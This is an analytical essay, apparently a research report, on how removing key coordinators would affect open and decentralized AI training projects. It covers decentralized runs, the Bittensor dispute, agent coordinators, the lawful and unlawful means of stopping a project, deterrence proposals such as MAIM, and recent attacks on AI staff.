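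The episode was too short to show how OpenAI would have done without Altman. ChatGPT kept working, but the day-to-day running of a finished model doesn't require a chief executive. Over the next year OpenAI lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer and several other senior people, and still released some of the world's best models. It was also hiring quickly and raising billions of dollars, so its success doesn't show that those people made no difference.

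### Why the AI cases are weak evidence

Adept said in 2024 that continuing with its original plan would have required a lot of effort to raise money, and Stability AI was already in financial trouble when its researchers left. Firms like these might have declined even if everyone had stayed.

Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found that replacing a founder improved a startup's performance, even though in a simple comparison startups that replaced their founders did worse than those that kept them. To isolate the effect of replacement, they used changes that 14 American states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving to join a rival. These changes affected how easily startups could hire outside executives, for reasons unrelated to how any particular startup was doing.

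This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Norwegian results. Investors who replace a founder can wait until they have found a better chief executive, and the founder may stay to help. When a founder dies, the firm has no time to prepare and also loses the founder's knowledge. The effect of losing a founder therefore depends a lot on how it happens.

Acquihires also move whole teams at once. If a leader and twenty-nine other researchers move to Google and do well there, their success doesn't show how the twenty-nine would have done without the leader. If the startup they left declines, that doesn't show how much any one of them mattered, because it lost all thirty. Its investors may have recovered their money in the deal, which gives them less reason to pay for rebuilding.

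The larger company usually also gives the team more computing power. A team could become less effective after a move and still produce better models because it can train larger ones. Comparing its models from before and after the move would then hide the loss of effectiveness.

### What would show that a field had slowed

Good evidence that losing one person slowed a field would come from a case where that person stopped working entirely, since someone who joins a competitor is still contributing, and did so for reasons unrelated to the work. A study would need to compare the field's progress with that of similar research areas that lost nobody. It would also need to count everyone's results, including newcomers', over several years, since the losses can be slow to appear.

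In AI, researchers could measure how long others took to produce the work that a departed colleague left unfinished. Suppose a researcher dies in January, two months before finishing a new training method, and another laboratory publishes the same method in August. The field has lost five months, from March to August. Outsiders wouldn't know that the researcher would have finished in March, but they could conclude that the delay was at most seven months.

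Image generation allows a rough version of this estimate. In August 2025, a year after Flux appeared, Alibaba released Qwen-Image, a strong open-weight image model. If the former Stability AI researchers had given up AI instead of starting a company, users of open models might have waited up to a year longer for something as good as Flux. The wait might have been longer if Alibaba's developers had learned from Flux, or shorter if another team had released a comparable model sooner.

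A single case would rarely be enough, because fields speed up and slow down for many reasons. Even with 452 deaths, the estimate for total output in the 2019 study by Azoulay and colleagues had a standard error of about 0.029 on a logarithmic scale. Uncertainty grows roughly with the square root as the number of cases falls, so for one death the standard error would be about

0.029 × √452 ≈ 0.62

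The number of articles in a scientist's fields would have to fall by about 70 percent after the scientist's death before the usual statistical test could distinguish the drop from chance. Losing one AI researcher could slow a field by 10 or even 25 percent without anyone being able to show it.

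## Which people a loosely organized AI project depends on

Losing one researcher may stop a project that relied on them, even if it has little effect on the field. How likely this is depends on the researcher's role. Thousands of people have the skills to do some of the work of making an open AI model, but other parts require a password, a contract or an understanding of one particular system.

### Seven jobs

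The estimates below are rough because nobody has measured how long it takes to replace people in these jobs. They assume that the project publishes its code and methods.

| Job | Who could take over | Time to replace them | What is usually public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the design | Thousands of people for a standard design, far fewer for a new training method | Days for a standard design, many months for a new method | Designs, settings and code of earlier models |
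| Preparing data | Thousands of people | Days with a ready-made dataset, months for a new one | Huge collections of web text |
| Running the training | Probably hundreds of people, few of whom know the project's own system | Weeks to months | Code, and sometimes saved versions of the model |
| Paying for or pooling computers | Companies, governments and networks with money or hardware to spare | Months, if anyone does it | Nothing that a successor can copy |
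| Fixing failures | People who know the system | Weeks to months | Code, and some accounts of past failures |
| Releasing the model | Anyone with a complete copy | Hours, or never if nobody has one | Nothing until the release |
| Adapting it afterwards | Many thousands of people | No time at all | The model itself |

Projects can borrow most of their design and data. The company Covenant AI and dozens of outside contributors trained a model called Covenant-72B over the internet. Its design follows the style of Meta's Llama 3, and its training data came mostly from a public collection of web text.

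Running the training is harder to hand over, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) show in *Covenant-72B*. Each contributor trained a copy of the model for 30 steps and then uploaded a compressed record of how that copy had changed. Software scored these records, averaged the best ones and moved the shared model:

new model = old model + a × average change

Nobody had to supervise this from round to round, but people had to choose a, which controls how far the model moves each round. It was 1 for most of the run. When progress stalled late in training, the team lowered it to 0.65, which helped. Earlier, fewer contributors had joined than the plan required, so the team changed the schedule so that training could run longer. Anyone can now read about both decisions, but a successor who took over halfway through would have had to diagnose the problems alone.

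Computers are the scarcest input for a decentralized AI project. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models. Computation for decentralized runs was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models, but Epoch AI doubted that decentralized projects could gather enough computers to catch up this decade. Even Prime Intellect, a company known for decentralized training, trained its INTELLECT-3 model centrally. A project's relationship with whoever supplies its computers may therefore be harder to replace than any technical skill.

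### Who controlled the collaborative runs

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, the collaboration that built the BLOOM language model, according to *BLOOM* (2022). Registration gave them access to the project's communication channels, so the figure doesn't show how many did much work. *BigScience* (2022) reports that they joined because they believed in the project or hoped for publications, contacts or jobs. Hugging Face coordinated them, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), and the training ran on a French public supercomputer.

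Later projects spread the computers out as well, but a small team usually kept control:

| Model | Parameters | Contributors | Who controlled the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | Over 1,200 registered | Hugging Face coordinated the working groups; a French public supercomputer did the training |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 30 suppliers of computers | Prime Intellect, which ran it with approved suppliers |
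| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Approved suppliers only | Nous Research, which chose the model and decided when to move on |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | At least 70, about 17 in a typical round | Covenant AI, which set the design, data and schedule |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines | Pluralis Research, which admitted machines and combined their work |

The number of contributors can make a run look more independent of its organizers than it is. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports 30 suppliers, but no more than 14 machines or clusters took part at once. Anyone could contribute to Covenant-72B without approval, but each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. With at most 20 contributors in each round, the run used roughly 160 chips at a time. Meta used more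 than 16,000 chips, though less powerful ones, for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

Pluralis-8B is the clearest example of a run that could withstand losing contributors but still depended on its operator. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report that machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, with little effect on the result. In tests on a smaller model, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85 percent of machines took part in the regular averaging of their work. But a single program operated by Pluralis admitted every new machine, and only Pluralis's own machines did the averaging. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized", although they hope to remove the need for a central operator.

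Nous Research gave part of the organizer's job to software. The "coordinator" in its Psyche network is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a ledger shared among many computers). Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that the program keeps the list of participants, helps assign data to them and moves the run from one stage to the next. If participants drop out, it can pause the run and start again when enough of them return.

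Nous chose which models the program would train. It planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the version that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion, or 6 percent. By then or soon afterwards, the company had turned to other models. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced them and described the network as having "no human intermediary". That may be true of the daily running of a training job, but not of choosing which jobs to run.

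### When the core team leaves

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted to build open language models. In early 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters, then among the largest anyone could download. Its founders left for companies around that time. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute with paid staff, and longtime contributors took charge.

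The group has kept working since, releasing a widely used family of research models in 2023 and a large collection of openly licensed text in 2025. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe how the group did all its research in public so that outsiders could follow it and join in at any stage. This probably made the handover easier. But the largest of the 2023 models had 12 billion parameters, fewer than the 2022 model. The founders' departure may not explain this, because by then companies with far more money were releasing open models, and the institute had chosen to focus on understanding models instead of making bigger ones.

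BigScience ended on schedule in 2022. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023) found that BigScience's members kept collaborating, but less intensively. The project's thousand members had relevant skills and a shared history, but they did not produce another BLOOM by themselves. Companies, including Hugging Face, again organized the next large effort of the same kind, which built models for writing code.

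The closest thing to a test came after Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency for AI work. In April 2026, a month after announcing the model, the company left Bittensor. Its founder accused a Bittensor co-founder of controlling the network even though three people appeared to share authority over upgrades, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The co-founder denied the charges, including the claim that he had cut off payments to Covenant AI's projects (The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026)).

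Two accounts differ on who carried out the recovery. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) says members of the community restarted three abandoned projects from public code, without a central operator. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* credits the same co-founder with rebuilding the training project within four days. He had written the original version of its system, which he replaced with a new one. Both outlets have an interest in the network looking healthy, but the second account is more specific and fits the later record better, since the co-founder is the first author listed on the technical report for the model that followed.

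The quick restart therefore shows how a network can recover from losing one expert team when it still has another expert. As in many open-source rescues, the person who stepped in already knew the project. The code was easy to recover, but Covenant AI's founder kept the key that proved project ownership. The co-founder told people not to buy the project's token until the matter was settled.

The new project, Teutonic, replaced joint training with a contest. Anyone could take the current best model, improve it by any method and submit the result. Software then tested both models on the same passages of text. The submitted model won only if it predicted the text better by a set margin and the difference was very unlikely to be due to luck. Submitted models won 203 of the 2,163 comparisons held from June to August 2026, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

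The winning model, Teutonic-I, has 8.6 billion parameters and, by its makers' figures, averaged 62.3 percent on eleven tests, compared with 57.6 percent for Covenant-72B. Its makers do not say what it started from, so the higher score may not mean a full recovery. Teutonic-I shares its design with Quasar-10B, which began with parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, according to AlphaNeural's *Quasar 10B*. If Teutonic-I did too, part of its ability came from training on Alibaba's computers. The contest could still have added a great deal, since Quasar-10B scored only 43.3 percent on the same tests.

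Teutonic-I is also much smaller than the trillion-parameter run that BlockEden.xyz had reported for May. Covenant AI said it would continue its work elsewhere, so its departure from the network resembles an acquihire more than the loss of a team to the field.

### Before, during and after training

If the organizers leave before training starts, a project may have only a plan and some promises of computers. People may have made those promises to the organizers personally, so a successor who can copy the plan in an afternoon may still spend months trying to renew the promises.

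Once training is under way, the project depends on whoever holds the unfinished model. Every contributor to Covenant-72B had a complete copy, so any of them could have kept it. Pluralis divided its model into seven parts and gave each contributor only one, partly so that nobody could take the whole model. Splitting the model protects the contributors' investment but makes the model easier to lose.

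Suppose that the operator and all its saved copies disappear, leaving 70 contributors, each of whom has a 20 percent chance of keeping their copy and sharing it. If ten people hold each of the seven parts, the chance of recovering any one part is

1 - 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

and the chance of recovering all seven is

0.89^7 ≈ 0.45

If each of the 70 people held the whole model instead, the chance of losing it would be 0.8^70, or about one in six million. Pluralis saved copies of the parts during its run, so it could presumably have put the model back together. The model is at risk only if those copies are lost too or nobody else can open them.

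Once a model is released, it no longer depends on the people who made it. BLOOM is still available more than four years after BigScience ended. Others can also build on a released model without its makers' help. Nous Research made Hermes 4.3 from an open model by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and did all of the additional training on Psyche.

Released models become outdated. Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was "a bit old fashioned in 2026". If the core team leaves, everyone who has the last model keeps it, but the next one may be delayed or never built.

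### Where the comparison with militants fails

Militant leaders are hard to replace because their groups are secretive, and a new member might learn little about the finances even in a year. Open AI projects don't have that secrecy. Lidin and colleagues published the settings of their Covenant-72B run, the saved models and an account of what went wrong, so an outsider could learn a lot about the project in a day.

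The need for computers, by contrast, makes an AI project more vulnerable than a militant group. Militants who lose their commander still have their rifles and can attack the next morning. An AI project that loses its computers can't train anything, however many skilled and committed people remain. Popular support can supply a militant group with most of what it needs, but thousands of enthusiasts with ordinary laptops would struggle to replace one data center.

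Another difference is that a militant group must keep fighting to count as active, while an AI project can publish one good model and break up, having achieved what its members wanted. Nobody involved in BigScience would call it a defeat, though it would count as dead under the two-year rule for militant groups.

### Would five projects all stop?

One project's chance of stopping says little about whether the work as a whole would stop. Suppose that five independent projects all lose their core teams, and that each survives with probability 0.4, close to the rate that Avelino and colleagues found for popular open-source projects. Each then has a 0.6 chance of stopping, and the chance that all five stop is

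0.6^5 ≈ 0.08

So there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of the five continues. This result depends heavily on the survival rate used. With the 27 percent rate that Nourry and colleagues found among more ordinary projects, the chance falls to 1 − 0.73^5, or about 79 percent.

Real projects are not independent. If three of the five rely on the same few people, they stop or survive together, which leaves only three separate chances:

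0.6^3 ≈ 0.22

A shared source of money or computers has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a common funder withdraws and ends all five. Otherwise each project has a 50 percent chance of stopping by itself. Any single project still stops with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, exactly as before, but the chance that they all stop is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^5 = 0.225

This is nearly three times the figure for independent projects, but someone who looked at the projects one at a time would see no difference.

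Projects also depend, less immediately, on the companies that publish their base models. Quasar-10B and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 both started from models by Alibaba's Qwen team, and Hermes 4.3 started from a ByteDance model. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, the projects that use Qwen could continue with the versions they have, but they would all fall behind over the next year or so unless they switched to another company's models.

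When one project closes, its contributors may move to the others with their computers and help those projects survive. The chance that all five close would then be less than 8 percent.

The most ambitious work may well stop even when some of the project will probably survive. If only one of the five has enough computers to train a large model, large-scale training still has a 60 percent chance of stopping.

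### AI agents as coordinators

AI agents can already do some of what coordinators do. In October 2026 Prime Intellect released a new version of Prime Agent, its program for running AI agents on software tasks. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that the old version organized the rewrite over two weeks. It divided the work among more than 2,000 agents, ordered the pieces by their dependencies, and checked the results. A recording of part of the effort shows 16,758 messages between agents.

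Assigning work and fitting the results together at that scale would take human managers months. But the old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, so nobody needed to decide on the goal. Prime Intellect also supplied more than 10,000 isolated computing environments and enough computing power to process 200 billion tokens. A volunteer community that had just lost its access to computers could not have done the same.

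Agents can also run experiments. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 attempts by 18 AI models, working by themselves, to speed up the training of a small language model. The best closed 82 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record in less than nine days, and the next best closed 54 percent. Stronger models have come out since. Covenant AI's team faced similar problems when it had to choose settings and work out why training had stalled, though a mistake in a run that lasts months wastes far more time and computing power than one in a small experiment.

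Agents should therefore do the most to shorten the time it takes to replace people who work on design, data and repairs. They help much less with persuading an institution to provide a supercomputer, or with settling a dispute over who has the right to decide, like the one between Covenant AI and Bittensor's co-founder. Bittensor's contest and Psyche's smart contract have the same limit, because software applies the rules but somebody has to write them and convince others to accept them. For example, Teutonic's organizers changed the mix of test data as the models improved, which influenced what every contestant tried to build.

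If agents raised each project's chance of survival from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance that five independent projects would all stop would fall from 8 percent (0.6^5) to 1 percent (0.4^5). But agents could also make projects less likely to survive. A person who can direct 2,000 agents has less reason to recruit and train other people, so a project that might once have had ten human contributors could end up with one. If that person were removed, agents would make the work easier to continue, but there might be nobody else who knew about the project and wanted to continue it.

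## Means of removal, law and side effects

A government or company could lawfully try to stop the coordinator of an AI project in several ways, but most of them would not prevent the work from continuing elsewhere.

| Means | Who could do it | Legal basis | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring away | Any employer or funder | An ordinary contract | The person's work on this project, but often not in the field |
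| Persuasion | Anyone | None needed, short of threats or harassment | The person's work, for as long as they stay convinced |
| Court order | A former employer, rights holder or regulator, through a judge | A broken contract, stolen secrets or a specific law | Named activities, within the court's reach |
| Sanctions | A government | A sanctions law, usually aimed at foreign threats | Payments and services, but not necessarily the work |
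| Prosecution | A public prosecutor | A specific crime, proved at trial | The person's work if they go to prison, and sometimes while they await trial |
| Detention | Police, or armed forces in wartime | Suspicion of a crime, or a serious security reason in wartime | The person's work while they are in custody |
| Killing | Nobody, lawfully, just to stop civilian research | None | The person's work, permanently |

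### What the lawful means can achieve

The teams that larger companies hired away from AI startups usually went on doing similar work. A funder who wanted the work to stop would have to pay people to do something else. From 1994 a center in Moscow, with American, European and Japanese money, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they wouldn't sell their skills to other states. That is feasible when the people with the skills are few and known. It would be harder with open AI projects, where paying coordinators to quit might also encourage others to start projects.

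Persuading one person rarely stops a project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no bomb, and the project went on without him. Persuading a whole field can work better. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain gene-splicing experiments, and laboratories largely held off until scientists agreed on safety rules the next year. But that pause was short, and few laboratories could have done the experiments.

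A court can bar someone from a particular task. In 2017 an American judge barred an engineer at Uber from working on laser sensors while Waymo, Google's sister company, sued over stolen files. Uber fired him, and its other engineers continued the work. But a volunteer who publishes their own code has usually broken no contract and stolen nothing. A US appeals court ruled in 2000 that the constitution protects source code as speech, which makes an order against publishing it harder to get.

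The closest case to a loosely organized AI project may be Tornado Cash, an open-source program that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. GitHub suspended its developers' accounts, and Dutch police arrested one of them. Use fell sharply, but the program ran on a blockchain and nobody could switch it off. An appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. By then a Dutch court had convicted the arrested developer of money laundering.

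A finished AI model would probably survive such measures in the same way. A training run is more vulnerable, because sanctions could stop companies from renting computers to the project even if every contributor stayed free.

### When a state may use lethal force

In peacetime, human rights law governs what a state may do to a programmer. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, forbids arbitrary killing and arbitrary detention. Most countries have joined it, although China has signed without ratifying. Under UN principles on policing, officers may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

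Someone whose model might endanger people in a few years doesn't pose that kind of threat. If the work is illegal, the police can arrest them, and if it is legal, the remedy is to change the law. Anyone who believes the eventual harm could be enormous still has to show that the danger is immediate and that nothing milder would work.

A state that kills or seizes someone in another country usually violates that country's sovereignty, unless the country consents or the state is acting in lawful self-defense. Price mentions that critics accused the United States of such a violation after the bin Laden raid. The U.S. killing of Anwar al-Awlaki raised a separate constitutional concern, because he was an American citizen and had no trial.

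The rules are looser in an armed conflict. Armed forces may attack enemy combatants, including scientists who serve in the military, but may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, must cause it directly, and must be meant to help one side against the other.

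Designing a weapon normally fails the second condition, because other people have to build and use it. Some of the experts consulted had doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear scientists in the Second World War, whose knowledge might have decided the outcome of the war. The guidance isn't binding, and the United States takes a broader view of direct participation. Even so, a volunteer who maintains a public model that an army has downloaded is much further from the fighting than a bomb designer.

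A different rule applies to buildings. A data center can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Its civilian staff remain civilians, and an attacker has to weigh the expected harm to them against that advantage.

A US executive order also bans assassination. President Gerald Ford introduced the ban in 1976, after a Senate investigation revealed CIA plots against foreign leaders, and Ronald Reagan's 1981 version forbids anyone working for the government to take part in assassination. The order doesn't define the word, and government lawyers have long held that it doesn't cover killing lawful targets in war or in self-defense. A president can rewrite or revoke the order, but revoking it would not legalize killing a civilian researcher, since the other laws would still apply.

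### What AI deterrence proposals say about people

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival that seems about to gain dominance through superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The steps it proposes escalate from spying and covert sabotage to cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centers and their power supplies.

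They don't propose killing or detaining researchers. Their plan does make people targets of espionage, and it includes some coercion, since "extorted insiders" might help with sabotage. They also warn that removing Chinese scientists from the United States en masse would drive talent abroad.

Their critics mostly argue about whether sabotage would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that it would probably only delay a project. Even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, likely affected just 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China kept sabotaging each other's AI projects, but both still made progress. The essay recommends acting much earlier, by limiting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers,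 and doesn't suggest acting against the people who work there.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects deterrence to slow AI without stopping it permanently. It warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes. Such strikes would endanger staff even without targeting them. A state that could no longer reach the machines might also be tempted to threaten the people who run them, which is a good reason for any agreement on sabotage to rule out such threats explicitly.

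Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) again discuss sabotaging projects, hardware and supply chains in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They argue that seeking dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that threatening sabotage in response is self-defense. Most lawyers would probably dispute the first claim. Even if it were right, it would only help justify force against the rival state, and that state's civilian programmers would keep their legal protection.

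The reply also compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Israel's killing of scientists in the 2025 war makes this comparison less reassuring, since it suggests that states trying to destroy a program may attack its people as well as its equipment.

### Whether removing one leader deters others

PoliSciData's *How Killing One Militant Can Deter Others* summarizes a 2018 study by Yasutaka Tominaga, who tested whether removing one group's leader deters other groups. Tominaga combined Price's list of removals with a database of terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2008. After a state captured one group's leader, other groups carried out fewer operations, and the reduction was larger among the captured leader's allies. Killings had no such effect, despite the summary's title.

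In Tominaga's interpretation, a capture shows other groups how capable and determined the state is. The summary suggests that killing sends a weaker signal because states often use low-risk methods such as drone strikes. That can explain only part of the result, since armed drones were used only in the last few years of the period.

The drop after captures could also have causes other than fear. The prisoner or seized records may lead the police to allied groups, or the state may be cracking down on every group at once. Allies may also attack less because they have lost a source of weapons or training. *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* (Blair, Horowitz and Potter, 2022) found that removing a leader, especially a founder, made a group's alliances more likely to end.

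The result is weak evidence about AI projects. Militants already know that the state is hunting them, and they learn from a capture how good it is at finding them. An AI coordinator who saw a colleague arrested would learn that work they had thought lawful could put them in prison. That might deter a hobbyist with a good job much more than a capture deters a militant. It might have little effect on staff at a government laboratory, which can offer them guards and legal protection.

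### Attacks on AI staff

Private individuals have already threatened and attacked people in the AI industry. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place after a man threatened staff there, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Stop AI, a protest group he was reportedly associated with, said it had alerted security at the major AI companies. PauseAI US, a separate campaign, condemned all threats and said its volunteers had to sign a commitment to nonviolence (*OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*).

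In April 2026 someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, without hurting anyone. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. PauseAI said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public forum over about two years, none of them an explicit call to violence (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). The head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026).

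Angelo's *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief asked industry leaders to tone down their own rhetoric about AI. The company was also hiring security staff. By July, OpenAI, Anthropic and others were spending millions of dollars to protect their executives, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026).

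Neither incident removed anyone from their work, so they provide no evidence of how losing someone would affect a project. They did make companies more guarded. Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026) raised the concern that the April attack could be used to justify surveillance, and in September Krištopaitytė reported on one such effort in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (2026). *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 article in a counterterrorism journal, warns that treating opposition to AI as a security threat would probably speed up violence, because people are more likely to turn to it when lawful ways of objecting seem closed.

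### Likely side effects

Relocation has the best evidence, because the evidence concerns scientists. Many scientists whom the Nazis dismissed continued their work abroad. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist it suspected of communist ties, and for five years kept him from leaving the country. He then went to China and led its missile program. An AI coordinator could move more easily than a rocket scientist if the project needs only code, but less easily if it depends on a particular data center.

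The evidence that threats lead to secrecy comes from militants and weapons programs. Al-Qaeda's leaders stopped meeting, and Iran suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors after the 2025 war. By analogy, threatened AI developers would hide their names and publish less. Without the public record, coordinators would be harder to replace, so a later removal could do the project more damage. But outsiders would also find it harder to learn what the project was building or to test whether it was safe. For a government mainly worried about dangerous AI, that loss would outweigh the gain.

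A project could also lose its more cautious members. Suppose 8 of its 20 contributors insist on safety tests, and outside pressure persuades 5 of them to quit. The share who insist on tests falls from 40 percent to 20 percent (3 of 15). Something similar can happen without outside pressure. In May 2024 both leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI resigned, one of them complaining that safety had become a lower priority, and the company disbanded the team. The argument that removal by force could also make a project less cautious rests on an analogy with militant groups, where killing a leader seems to loosen restraint only if the leader was more restrained than the followers.

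The same war between Israel and Iran offers some evidence of retaliation. Two days after Israel began killing Iranian scientists in June 2025, an Iranian missile wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute, a leading Israeli research center. Iran had other reasons to fire at Israel, so the killings may not have caused that strike. A state may also turn on its own researchers. That August, Iran executed a nuclear scientist whom it accused of giving Israel information about a colleague killed in the war. We can only guess whether governments would behave this way over AI, but the United States and China employ many of the world's leading AI researchers, and each would put its own researchers at risk by targeting the other's.
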